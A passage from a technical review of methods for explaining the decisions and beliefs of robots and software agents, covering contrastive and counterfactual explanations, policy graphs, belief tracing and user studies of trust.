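- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the person asks instead why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the only remaining factors are that it had its own card and preferred to use it. The agent could have got coffee from the kitchen with either card, so its reasons for choosing the kitchen don't explain its choice of card. The method removes the goals and conditions that the two actions share, but keeps those relevant to the choice between them. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about those actions if they had found them surprising.

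If the person doesn't name an alternative, the method finds every action that the agent could have started with at one of its choices, explains the decision in contrast to each, and combines the explanations. The result is longer than an explanation for one stated alternative, and it may miss the alternative the person had in mind. Winikoff describes a valid alternative as something the agent did not do but could have done instead of what it did. The kitchen robot does go to the table, but later, so a question about the order of its steps doesn't fit this description.

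Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees with at least 20 nodes each to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once full explanations had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive version stayed roughly constant as the full version grew. The reduction in length is therefore largest for agents with complicated plans, whose full explanations would be hardest to read.

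### How people responded to the shorter explanations

Winikoff then tested the explanations on adults fluent in English, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Of the 161 people who responded, he excluded 30 who failed at least one attention check and another 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. Because trust was also one of the outcomes, the second exclusion could have affected the results.

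Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. After each scenario, they rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. Those who received an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their own understanding. After the third scenario for each system, everyone completed a longer trust questionnaire. At the end, all three groups compared the full and contrastive explanations side by side.

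The table gives the contrastive explanations with the significant results for preference and for belief that the system had acted correctly.

| Action | Contrastive explanation | Preferred version | Belief that the action was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than full |
| Robot mixes by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than full |
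| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full | Higher with none than full |
| Drone heads for the charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full | Higher with none than full |
| Drone hands over supplies | It is with the responder and holding the supplies, which it has not yet delivered | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Drone heads for the depot | It is not holding the supplies and is not at the depot | No significant difference | No significant difference |

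People's preferences probably depend on whether the explanation addressed the alternative they had in mind. For the spatula, the software explained why the robot had not flipped the pancake by throwing it. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have considered this likely, and the contrastive version left out that the first side was ready. In the charging example, the drone had just agreed to guide a responder, so a reader would probably want to know why it wasn't doing so. The full explanation included the low battery, while the contrastive one explained only why the drone was travelling to the charger instead of already charging.

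Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones on the longer questionnaire. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, and both differences were statistically significant. The drone result may partly reflect errors in the full explanations. Two of them mention a task to guide the responder, although the scenarios describe delivering supplies, and the contrastive versions leave this out. Some of the full explanations were also clumsy. In one, the robot explained that it had not collected the ingredients, had not collected everything it needed and wanted to collect everything it needed. The comparison therefore doesn't show how contrastive explanations would fare against well-written full ones.

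The evidence on understanding is weaker. Participants rated their understanding higher with contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios, mixing by hand (p = 0.041). With six tests, one result near the usual threshold of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. There were also no significant differences in the perceived quality of the explanations or their level of detail. Winikoff did not test participants' understanding, and the group without explanations did not rate its own, so the study can't show whether having an explanation improved understanding.

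Explanations did not significantly increase trust. Median trust in both systems was slightly higher without an explanation than with a full one, but not significantly so. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from no explanation. Winikoff writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with having none, which is a broader claim than his results support.

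Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust and confidence. Another possibility is that an explanation prompts people to question an action they would otherwise have accepted. This would be useful if the system had made a mistake, but Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so the study doesn't show whether explanations help people notice errors. Participants who generally trusted technology more also tended to trust both systems more.

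### Searching for a change that would alter the decision

Winikoff's method removes factors by following the structure of the goal-plan tree. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) tests whether changing a factor would have changed the decision. Johnson's Debrief program worked similarly, but Love and colleagues search for changes that would have led to a particular alternative.

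Their method applies to behaviour trees, a common way to program robots. A behaviour tree is a branching structure that the robot runs through repeatedly from the top. The ends of the branches, called leaves, either check a condition or carry out an action, and each returns success, failure or "running". Two kinds of node control the order. Both run their branches from left to right, but a sequence node moves on only when a branch succeeds, while a fallback node moves on only when one fails.

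A kitchen robot could use a fallback node with two leaves, one that checks whether the dishwasher is open and one that opens it. A sequence node could run this fallback before sending the robot to fetch the cup. If the door is closed, the check fails and the robot opens the dishwasher. Otherwise, the check succeeds and the robot goes straight to the table.

The software turns the tree into a causal model, a network that records which variables affect which others. Each node has a variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned, and action nodes also have one for the action chosen. The tree's rules supply many of the links. In the kitchen tree, for instance, whether the robot opens the door depends on whether the check failed.

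A developer has to supply the rest, including which facts each leaf reads or changes and how those facts affect one another. The model contains separate copies of a fact for different moments, so an action can depend on the door's earlier state and change its later state.

While the robot works, it records every change of state and the result of each node. When someone asks why it chose one action rather than another, the software restores the recorded values and searches the model:

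1. It keeps only the variables that could have influenced the decision.
2. It changes one of them to another possible value and recalculates everything that depends on it.
3. If the robot would now have chosen the alternative in the question, the original value counts as a reason.
4. If no single change works, the software tries two changes together, then three, up to a fixed limit.

Love and colleagues give the example of a robot that shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory. After a wrong answer, the robot ends the exercise, and a caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence. The search finds that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

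The same approach would remove the irrelevant condition, the used cup, from the dishwasher explanation. The closed door explains why the robot went to the dishwasher rather than the table. The used cup does not explain that choice, because with a clean cup the robot would have had no reason to go to either place.

To test the method, Love and colleagues changed one variable at the start of a simulation and checked whether the search identified it as a reason for the first change in behaviour. Behaviour changed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees, and in 196 of 200 in a larger simulation of the memory exercise. The list of explanations included the altered variable every time, and took about half a second on average to produce in the memory exercise.

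These results show that the search works when the causal model is right. In the memory exercise, Love and colleagues built the model to match the rules of their own simulation. If a developer left a link out of the model, the search would miss some true explanations. The method also assumes that the same situation always leads to the same decision and outcome, which is rarely true with noisy sensors and physical movement.

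A list that includes the right reason may still be hard to use. In the memory exercise, the search returned 9.7 explanations on average and as many as 37. The lists were short when the altered variable was frustration, which only one part of the tree used, and much longer when it was memory. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the lists by relevance, but they have not tested the explanations from behaviour trees on people.

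Two language models, phi4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also received the same information. They identified the altered variable in 6% to 53% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. Both were small enough to run on a single computer, so the comparison provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. But it shows that a fluent explanation can be wrong even when the model has a complete record of what happened.

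A language model can also choose which counterfactuals to test and leave the calculation to a simulator. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to self-driving cars. In one example, a car changes lanes after another car merges in front of it. When the language model has the simulator remove the merging car, the first car stays in its lane. After several such tests, the language model writes an explanation that cites the merging car.

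This approach raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% over baseline methods with all five language models that Gyevnár and colleagues tried. However, the evaluator was another language model, so the result isn't evidence that people would understand the cars better. The approach also needs a simulator that closely matches how the cars behave.

### Inferring a purpose from outside

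Some agents are opaque, with no plan or control program to read. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for explaining such agents from their observed behaviour. According to the project page by HPAI-BSC, a research group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, the method calculates whether the agent's behaviour is likely to bring about something an observer would recognise as desirable, without assuming that the agent keeps track of any goals.

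The observer first divides the recorded situations into a manageable number of states. For each state $s$, the software counts how often the agent took each action $a$ and which state $s'$ followed. These counts give the probability of each step:

$$P(s',a\mid s)=P(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The observer also lists desires that the agent might have. As Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, explains, a desire $d$ consists of a desirable action $a_d$ and a set of states $S_d$ in which that action counts. For a kitchen robot, the action could be putting down a cup, and the states could be those in which the robot is at the open dishwasher with a used cup. The intention towards the desire, $I_d(s)$, is the probability that the agent, starting from state $s$, will reach one of those states and perform the action:

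$$I_d(s)=\sum_{\text{paths}}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}P(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\right]P(a_d\mid s_n)$$

Each path starts at $s_0=s$ and ends the first time the agent performs $a_d$ in a state $s_n \in S_d$. The formula multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results. This intention is a number that an observer calculates, unlike a BDI agent's intention.

Suppose two robots each stand beside a used cup, and the dishwasher is already open. Robot A reaches for the cup 90% of the time, but its grip holds in only half of its attempts. Robot B reaches for the cup only half the time, but its grip holds in 90% of its attempts. A robot that doesn't reach for the cup leaves the kitchen for good. If the cup slips, it breaks. If the grip holds, the robot always puts the cup in the dishwasher.

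| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching for the cup | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the grip holds | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Intention | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Potential intention | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Both robots have an intention of 0.45. Robot A nearly always tries to store the cup but often fails, while Robot B often doesn't try, even though it would usually succeed. The formula combines the probability that the agent chooses an action, $P(a\mid s)$, with the probability that the action leads to a particular next state, $P(s'\mid s,a)$. Montese points out that a high value could therefore mean that the agent strongly favours an outcome, that the outcome is easy to achieve, or both.

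To separate the two, she proposes a second value, potential intention. This is the highest intention value the agent could reach if it were free to choose every action until it fulfilled the desire. Robot A's intention of 0.45 is close to its potential of 0.5, so its choices are nearly as good as they could be for this purpose. Robot B's intention is only half of its potential of 0.9. Montese describes this as ongoing work and reports no tests yet.

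Montese and her colleagues have applied policy graphs to recordings of self-driving cars. If someone asks why a car stopped, the software finds the desires with high intention values in that situation and checks whether stopping fulfilled one of them. It could then explain that the car had a high intention to avoid collisions and stopped for that purpose. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao et al., 2025) calls this kind of explanation "telic", meaning that it explains an action by the situation the action helps to bring about.

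A high intention value doesn't prove that the agent was pursuing the outcome. If a robot always passes a window on its way to the dishwasher, an observer who lists "pass the window" as a desire will get a high value for what may be only a side effect. Listing "stop by the window" instead would produce no match unless the robot stopped there. The method also can't find a purpose that the observer didn't list.

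Policy graphs show little about the alternative the agent rejected. Montese is therefore working on explanations of how an agent ranks its desires, which is one level of a wider scheme called the ladder of intentions. In her example, a car has two desires, to change lanes and to stay safe, and it stops when another vehicle cuts in. An explanation at this level would add that the car had expected to fulfill both desires but put safety first when it detected the other vehicle.

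### Where the decision layer stops

The plan-based and counterfactual methods can identify which belief was decisive. The kitchen robot believed that the dishwasher was closed, and the memory-exercise robot believed that the person was frustrated. Neither explanation covers why the robot held that belief. A caregiver who thought the person was calm would learn that frustration had mattered, but not whether the robot had inferred it from the person's face, their wrong answers or something else.

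Love and colleagues allow follow-up questions that can trace a cause further back. In the memory exercise, a caregiver could ask why the person's engagement was low, and the search might find that their attention was low. This would explain why the person was less engaged, but not why the robot thought so. The model treats the person's state as something the robot can read directly, so it has no separate variable for the robot's estimate or the evidence behind it.

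In *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2026) list this as a problem for future work. They want a robot to be able to say "I thought you were frustrated", so that a person can notice when its view of the situation differs from their own.

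## Explaining the beliefs behind the decision

A caregiver who learns that a robot ended an exercise because a person was frustrated may ask why the robot believed that. To answer, the agent needs a link between the belief and what supports it. An agent that reasons with logical rules can trace the belief back through those rules to the facts it started from. An agent that reasons with probabilities assigns one to each belief and raises or lowers it as observations arrive.

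The practice of recording a belief's support comes from truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle and others developed in the late 1970s. These programs store each belief with its justifications, meaning the other beliefs it depends on. A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. For example, a program could believe that a book is in the library as long as it has no belief that someone borrowed it. When a belief is withdrawn, the program finds the beliefs that depended on it and withdraws any that have no other support. The program can also answer "why do you believe that?" by looking up the justification and reporting it.

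### Tracing a belief through the rules

In 2021, Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis described software that lets a two-armed Baxter robot answer such questions about the cubes, fruit and toys it stacks on a table. When someone asks a question, the software reconstructs the justification from the robot's rules, observations and record of past actions instead of retrieving a stored one.

Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, an earlier version of this work, give an example of the search. A person asks why the robot did not pick up a purple cube at step 3. The software looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the fact in the question and checks whether the robot believed the rule's conditions at that step. It then treats each condition as a new belief to explain:

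1. The robot cannot pick up an object that is below another object. It believed that the purple cube was below a blue cube, so this rule applies.
2. One object is below another if the other is above it. The robot believed that the blue cube was above the purple one.
3. One object is above another if it is on it. The robot believed that the blue cube was on the purple one.
4. Putting one object down on another causes the first to be on the second. The robot's record shows that it put the blue cube on the purple cube at step 2, so the search can stop.

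The robot can then answer that it had just put the blue cube on top of the purple one. Another branch of the search would give a circular answer, because the rule in the second step works in both directions and leads from "the blue cube is above" back to the starting belief, "the purple cube is below". A useful branch has to end in an action or an observation. When several branches support a belief, the software picks one at random, so two people who ask the same question could hear different reasons.

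To test the robot's answers, Mota and colleagues set up 40 arrangements of real objects with five goals for each. They asked the robot four questions about each of the 200 resulting plans and compared its answers with expected ones, which they had prepared partly by hand. They measured precision, the share of items in the robot's answer that belonged there, and recall, the share of expected items that the robot mentioned. They ran the test with and without several rules that the robot had learned.

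| Question | Precision without learned rules | Precision with them | Recall without learned rules | Recall with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the plan? | 79% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Why this action? | 76% | 95% | 67% | 95% |
| Why not another action? | 97% | 97% | 64% | 100% |
| Why this belief? | 97% | 99% | 96% | 100% |

In simulated scenes with more objects, the learned rules raised precision for belief questions from 93% to 98% and recall from 90% to 99%. The robot probably answered these questions well even without the rules because many of the questions need only one step. For example, when asked why it believed that a red cube had been below a blue one at the start, it answered that it had observed the red cube there. Beliefs about the results of its own actions are harder to explain. The robot could explain its belief that a white cube was on a green cylinder by saying that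 it had put the cube there, but only after it had learned that putting one object down on another leaves it there.

The high scores mean that the software finds the right support in the robot's records. The records can still be wrong, and Mota and colleagues estimate that the robot misrecognised spatial relations about 15% of the time. A robot that had mistaken which cube was on top could give a complete and faithful account of a false belief. The trials also didn't test the answers on people, so they don't show whether people would find them clear.

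Another limitation is that the robot's answers include facts but not rules. When a person asks why the robot did not put a pitcher on a toy duck, it replies that the duck has an irregular surface. The listener has to guess the rule, which is that objects on irregular surfaces are unstable. Mota and Sridharan note that this rule may need revising if the robot finds that some irregular surfaces do hold objects. Until the rule is revised, the robot could refuse a safe request and give a true fact about the duck as its reason, without indicating that the rule was wrong.

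### When an observation overturns an assumption

Some beliefs start as assumptions. The delivery robot's general rule that books are in the library is one source of them, and such a rule is known as a default. In one dialogue from Sridharan and Meadows, a person asks the robot why it believes that a heavy encyclopedia is in the study. The robot's answer, with the reasoning behind it, has three stages:

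1. At time 0, the robot applied the default and assumed that the encyclopedia was in the library.
2. At time 4, it observed the encyclopedia in the study. The robot also assumes that objects stay where they are unless something moves them, so the encyclopedia should still have been in the library. Its beliefs now contradicted one another.
3. To remove the contradiction, the robot treated the encyclopedia as an exception to the default and inferred that it had been in the study since time 0.

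A consistency-restoring rule allows the third step. It lets the robot suppose that a default is wrong in a particular case, but only if its beliefs would otherwise be inconsistent. The robot keeps the default, so it would still expect to find the next book in the library.

The robot's answer includes both the belief it gave up and the one that replaced it. The robot needs the old belief to explain earlier decisions. Suppose it had set off for the library at time 2 to fetch the encyclopedia, which it then believed was there. It now believes the encyclopedia was in the study at that time. If the software had overwritten the old belief, the robot could not sensibly explain the trip. It needs a record of what it believed at time 2 as well as its current belief about where the book was at time 2.

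The inference in the third stage also depends on nobody having moved the encyclopedia. If a colleague carried it from the library to the study at time 3, the original assumption was correct. The software can represent actions by others as explanations for surprising observations, but the robot's answer does not mention this possibility. The answer does give the time from which the robot thinks the book was in the study, so the colleague could at least correct the robot.

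Baxter's answers can hide an exception of this kind. The robot assumes that a large object on a small one is unstable, which normally stops it from putting things on the small blue cube. When a person tells it to put a tennis ball there, it makes an exception and obeys. If the person then asks why it believes the ball is on the cube, the robot replies that it observed the ball there. This answers the question but doesn't tell the person that the robot set aside a safety assumption to follow the order.

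### Beliefs with a probability

A robot with unreliable sensors can keep a probability for each belief and update it after every observation. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a book is in the office. It points its camera into the room, and its detector reports a book. When the book is there, the detector reports it 90% of the time. When the book is absent, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If $B$ means that the book is in the office and $D$ means that the detector reports it, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

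$$P(B\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid B)P(B)}{P(D\mid B)P(B)+P(D\mid\neg B)P(\neg B)}=\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.05\times0.8}\approx0.82$$

The same calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers. In 100 such situations, the book would be in the office 20 times, and the detector would report it in 18 of those. The book would be elsewhere the other 80 times, and the detector would give a false alarm in 4 of those. The detector would therefore report a book 22 times and be right 18 times.

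The robot then has to put this into words. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, developed sentence templates for this purpose. They used a simulated robot that chooses its actions with a partially observable Markov decision problem, or POMDP. This is a model of the possible states of the world, the robot's actions and their effects, the observations it might receive, how reliable those observations are, and how desirable each outcome is. Each part of the model has its own template, so the robot can report its conclusion, its confidence, what its sensors detected or how often a sensor fails. Applied to the book, the templates would give sentences like these:

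| Sentence | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "I think the book is in the office." | The conclusion | How likely it is to be wrong |
| "I am 82% confident that the book is in the office." | The strength of the belief | The starting probability and the evidence |
| "My camera detected the book in the office." | The evidence | The starting probability and the detector's reliability |
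| "My camera misses books 10% of the time." | One of the detector's error rates | The other error rate |

Robots with quite different evidence could give the same percentage. A second robot might start with a probability of 0.5 and have a poorer detector, with the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.2. After a detection, it would also be 82% confident. If both detectors then turned out to be broken, the first robot should go back to 20% and the second to 50%, but someone who had heard only "82%" couldn't know this.

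Reporting only the observation can also mislead. If the starting probability had been 0.01, the same detection would have raised it to only about 0.15. "My camera detected the book" would still be true, but the book would probably be somewhere else.

The sentence about reliability leaves out the false-alarm rate, which matters more to the listener than the miss rate when a robot reports that it has found something. A detector that never missed a book would raise the result only from 0.82 to 0.83, while one with twice as many false alarms would lower it to 0.69. The miss rate matters more when the robot reports finding nothing, as in Wang, Pynadath and Hill's example of image processing that fails to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time.

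It's unclear whether a robot should express probabilities as numbers or words. Wang, Pynadath and Hill cite a survey which found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but use words to express them to others. They also cite a medical study in which people made better decisions with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", but said they preferred words.

Like the delivery robot, Baxter can discard a probability before it reports anything, because its software records a sufficiently probable observation as certain. With a threshold of 0.9, one detection of the book at 0.82 would not be recorded as certain. A second detection would raise the probability to about 0.99, and from then on the robot would report only that it had observed the book in the office. The 0.99 figure assumes that the two detections are independent, but a detector that mistook a box for the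 book would probably make the same mistake twice, so the robot could record something false as certain.

### What people can tell about a robot's perception

All of these methods respond to a question about a particular belief, so the person needs some idea of which belief to ask about. This is harder with a robot than with another person. To make sense of a robot's behaviour, people need to judge what it knows about its surroundings from perception, but most people don't understand how robots perceive things. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke named this difficulty the perceptual belief problem in 2021.

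People can usually tell what another person perceives. Someone facing an open dishwasher can presumably see that it is open. A robot facing the same dishwasher may have no camera in its head, or no software that recognises dishwashers. It may also perceive things that a person in its position could not. Baxter photographed the table with cameras on its grippers, so watching its head would not have shown where it was looking.

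A person may underestimate what the robot has perceived and warn it about an obstacle it has already detected, or overestimate it and fail to warn the robot about one it has missed. They may also refer to "that cup" when the robot has detected no cup. Explaining the robot's belief can correct such a mistake, but often the person asks for an explanation only after the robot has done something surprising. The robot could instead report what it has perceived without being asked, although a complete list would include a lot of information that people don't want.

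### How people rate explanations that include beliefs

Maaike Harbers, Joost Broekens and colleagues ran some of the first user tests of these explanations with BDI agents in 2010. In one, 20 trainees chose which of four types of explanation for a virtual agent's behaviour they considered most useful. In another, 30 people rated the usefulness and naturalness of three types. The best type depended on the action, so the results did not favour beliefs or goals in general. Wang and colleagues cite the first study as showing that how abstract an agent's goals are affects understanding, but it measured the trainees' opinions of the explanations, not their understanding.

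In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (2024), Kopecka, Such and Luck tested a suggestion from that earlier research that robots should combine goals and beliefs in their explanations. They recruited 512 people in the UK through Prolific and kept 468, after excluding those who failed attention checks or gave the same answer to a whole set of questions. Participants read about 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation was for understanding the action.

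The explanations gave a belief, a goal, both, or only a restatement of the action. For example, the belief explanation for why the robot had prepared a meal was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Each participant saw seven explanations of each type, and which type went with which action varied between four groups. The scores for each type are sums of seven ratings, so they range from 7 to 49:

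| Explanation | Median score | Median after subtracting the score for restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 | 20 |
| Belief | 38 | 16 |
| Goal | 36 | 14 |
| Restated action | 20 | – |

About 64% of participants rated explanations with both a goal and a belief highest or tied for highest. These explanations contained more information than the others and were probably longer, so the study can't separate the benefit of combining goals and beliefs from a preference for fuller answers.

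The original scores for beliefs and goals did not differ significantly. Kopecka and colleagues then subtracted each person's score for restated actions, to remove a general tendency to like explanations, and found that beliefs scored significantly higher than goals. But subtracting the same number from all of a person's scores can't change whether they rated beliefs above goals. The new result must come from the test itself, which ranked three types of explanation instead of four and so had fewer comparisons to correct for. It suggests a small preference for beliefs.

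#### Differences between users

Kopecka and colleagues also measured how participants thought and how they felt about the robot. The table gives each statistically significant change in the original scores per one-point increase in a characteristic.

| Characteristic | Belief | Goal | Both | Restated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the robot rational | +0.84 | +0.81 | +0.60 | – |
| Considers the robot autonomous | +0.50 | – | +0.46 | – |
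| Has a positive attitude to the robot | +0.92 | +1.43 | +0.78 | +1.56 |
| Feels anxious about the robot | – | – | – | – |
| Enjoys effortful thinking | – | – | – | – |
| Attributes causes to the interaction of actor and situation | – | – | +0.64 | – |
| Attends to the whole scene more than its details | – | – | – | – |

People who considered the robot rational gave higher ratings to every explanation that included a reason, and people with a positive attitude toward it gave higher ratings to every explanation, including restatements. Enjoyment of effortful thinking made no significant difference. All three had been predicted to make people prefer beliefs. The effects are small. Someone at the top of the seven-point rationality scale would score beliefs about 5 points out of 49 higher than someone at the bottom.

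After subtracting the score for restated actions, Kopecka and colleagues found that more anxious people gave significantly lower scores to all three types of reason. They suggest that these people may not want to engage with the robot's reasoning. However, before the subtraction, anxiety had only weak, non-significant effects on the scores for reasons (between −0.20 and −0.41). Most of the difference comes from the score for restated actions, which was about 1 point higher for each point of anxiety, though this was not significant either. The data would fit equally well if anxious people minded empty explanations less.

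The same applies to people who attend to the whole scene. For each additional point on the scale measuring this tendency, their adjusted score for beliefs was 1.17 points lower, but their original score was only 0.09 points lower. Kaptein and colleagues had earlier compared children's and adults' preferences for explanations based on goals and beliefs.

#### Which beliefs to include

The kitchen survey by Wang and colleagues addresses a different question, because it compares a few relevant beliefs with a long list of them. Participants read at least three of six scenarios and rated six explanations of the robot's action in each, including three types not yet mentioned:

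| Content of the explanation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| Key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

The key circumstances are themselves beliefs, such as the robot's belief that the dishwasher is closed. The top score therefore supports selecting beliefs carefully, since explanations with more beliefs or an unnecessary action were rated lower. But Wang and colleagues report no statistical tests of these differences. Each person also rated several scenarios, so there are fewer independent opinions than ratings. The gap between goals and beliefs is too large for this to matter much, but the gap between 4.38 and 4.06 is less certain.

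### Why goals did well in one survey and badly in the other

The two surveys found similar ratings for beliefs but very different ratings for goals. Converting both sets of scores to a scale from 0% (the lowest possible rating) to 100% (the highest) makes them easier to compare, but the comparison is still rough because one survey reports medians and the other reports means.

| Explanation | Kopecka and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
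|---|---|---|
| Action only | 31% | 13% |
| Goal only | 69% | 15% |
| Beliefs only | 74% | 72% |
| Highest-rated type | 83% | 85% |

One likely reason is that the people in the kitchen scenarios already knew the goal, but participants in the UK survey read about an action with no order before it, so the goal could be new to them.

The kitchen survey also used actions that people were likely to find surprising. The goal of storing the cups couldn't explain why the robot went to the dishwasher before the table. For an ordinary action, such as preparing a meal, the goal may be enough of an explanation.

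How general the goal is could also matter. Wang and colleagues used the robot's high-level goal, which explains almost anything the robot does. Kopecka and colleagues took theirs from a tree of goals, with "to meet the user's need" at the top and more specific goals below it. A specific goal rules out more alternatives, so the listener learns more from it.

Finally, participants in the kitchen survey rated six explanations of the same action, while those in the UK survey saw one explanation per page. A bare goal may have looked worse to the kitchen participants because they also saw a full answer. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would have to vary them separately, for example by giving the same explanation to people who had set the robot's goal and to people who had not.

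All these results, including those from 2010, measure people's opinions of the explanations and not their understanding of the agent.

### Using a robot's beliefs to make a decision

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, describes an experiment in which 160 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, worked with the simulated reconnaissance robot on three missions. On each mission, they had to search eight buildings in a town. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in, and so had a reason to use what the robot said about its beliefs.

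Gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. A participant who entered a dangerous building without it would die in the simulation and have to start the search again. Half of the robot's versions were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed gunmen, so they occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Each participant worked with one version throughout, which gave its conclusion in one of three ways:

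- with no explanation,
- with its confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment",
- or with what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

The confidence figure could change a sensible person's decision. Suppose starting again would take ten minutes. Wearing the gear adds one minute, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 10%. Someone who hears only that the robot thinks a building is safe might go in unprotected. If they also hear that it is 78% confident, they have good reason to put the gear on.

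The sensor readings are harder to turn into a decision, but they can help a person find the fault. If the microphone picks up a threatening conversation while the camera shows nobody, the participant may start to suspect the camera. After encountering a few gunmen the camera missed, they could learn to ignore its readings. The confidence figure also falls when the sensors disagree, but a person can't tell from it which sensor is wrong.

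Wang, Pynadath and Hill report that explanations improved transparency, trust and team performance, and that the effects depended on what the explanations contained. Their 2016 paper gives the same overall result for 220 people. Its experiment kept the two levels of robot ability and the versions with a confidence figure and with no explanation, but the other versions reported either two sensor readings or three. The experiments share a task, most of their conditions and probably many of their participants, so they are best treated as one body of evidence. The 2016 paper also combined two rounds. The first compared no explanation with two sensor readings, and the researchers added the other explanations after a preliminary analysis, so some comparisons are between people recruited at different times.

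They measured trust with questionnaires and by compliance, meaning how often participants followed the robot's recommendations. Higher compliance is an improvement only when the recommendation is right. A participant who believed every report from the robot with the faulty camera would score high on trust but die repeatedly. Team performance is a better guide, because it depends on when people follow the robot as well as how often. But an explanation from the robot that is always right could improve performance just by making people more willing to obey. The robot with the faulty camera provides the stronger test, because its teammates do best if they can tell from its reports when to doubt it.

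## Explaining the experience behind the beliefs

When a robot reports that a building is safe, a teammate who distrusts its camera might ask what the camera showed, or how the robot learned to treat that kind of picture as a sign of safety. Both questions are about experience. To answer the first, the robot needs a stored observation from the current task. The second concerns earlier training, which may survive only as a rule or as the weights of a neural network.

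An agent can also remember a lesson without keeping a record of the experience behind it. The kitchen robot may have needed dozens of attempts to learn that it cannot put a cup in the dishwasher while the door is shut, and may have recorded none of them.

### Narrating a route

The simplest store of observations is a log, a list of events with their times, like the one Baxter's answers are based on. Love and colleagues call their robot's record of past states an episodic memory, the psychological term for a person's memory of particular events.

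Usually only programmers can read a log. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, wrote software that describes in English a mobile robot's route through three connected buildings. The robot's map stores points with their coordinates, building and floor, along with labels such as room numbers. It also stores the distance and travel time between connected points. A route consists of a start, a finish, the points where the robot turns and the straight lines between them.

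The listener's preferences set the vocabulary, the part of the route to describe and the level of detail. The vocabulary ranges from raw coordinates to landmarks such as kitchens and corridors. The software labels the route in the chosen vocabulary, cuts it to the requested part and divides that part into segments, which are shorter when the listener wants more detail. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then".

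In one example, the robot travels from an office on the third floor to another on the seventh. A detailed account based on landmarks has seven segments, including a corridor, the lift, a bridge and a kitchen. Someone who had walked with the robot only on the seventh floor could instead learn that it travelled 56.18 metres there in 75 seconds.

Rosenthal and colleagues generated narrations of 24 random routes at all 36 combinations of settings. Detailed narrations averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, while the shortest kind averaged 10 to 18. The settings changed the length as intended, but nobody tested whether the narrations helped listeners.

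These narrations may also contain little of the robot's experience. The software produces them from the planned route and the map, and uses the same method for journeys the robot has not yet made. If the robot waited ten minutes for a lift, a narration that describes the route by landmarks would be the same as for a trip without delays. Rosenthal and colleagues mention an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late, but their templates cover places, distances and times, not the cause of a delay.

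Later software bases its explanations on what happened during the task. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes narrations based on a robot's observations, its internal status and its plan. In "alert" mode, the robot mentions only what needs the user's attention. In "info" mode, it gives a summary without numbers or the names of parts, and in "debug" mode it includes everything. An "info" narration would omit a fault that showed up only as an odd sensor reading, even though the robot had recorded the reading.

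### Searching months of memory

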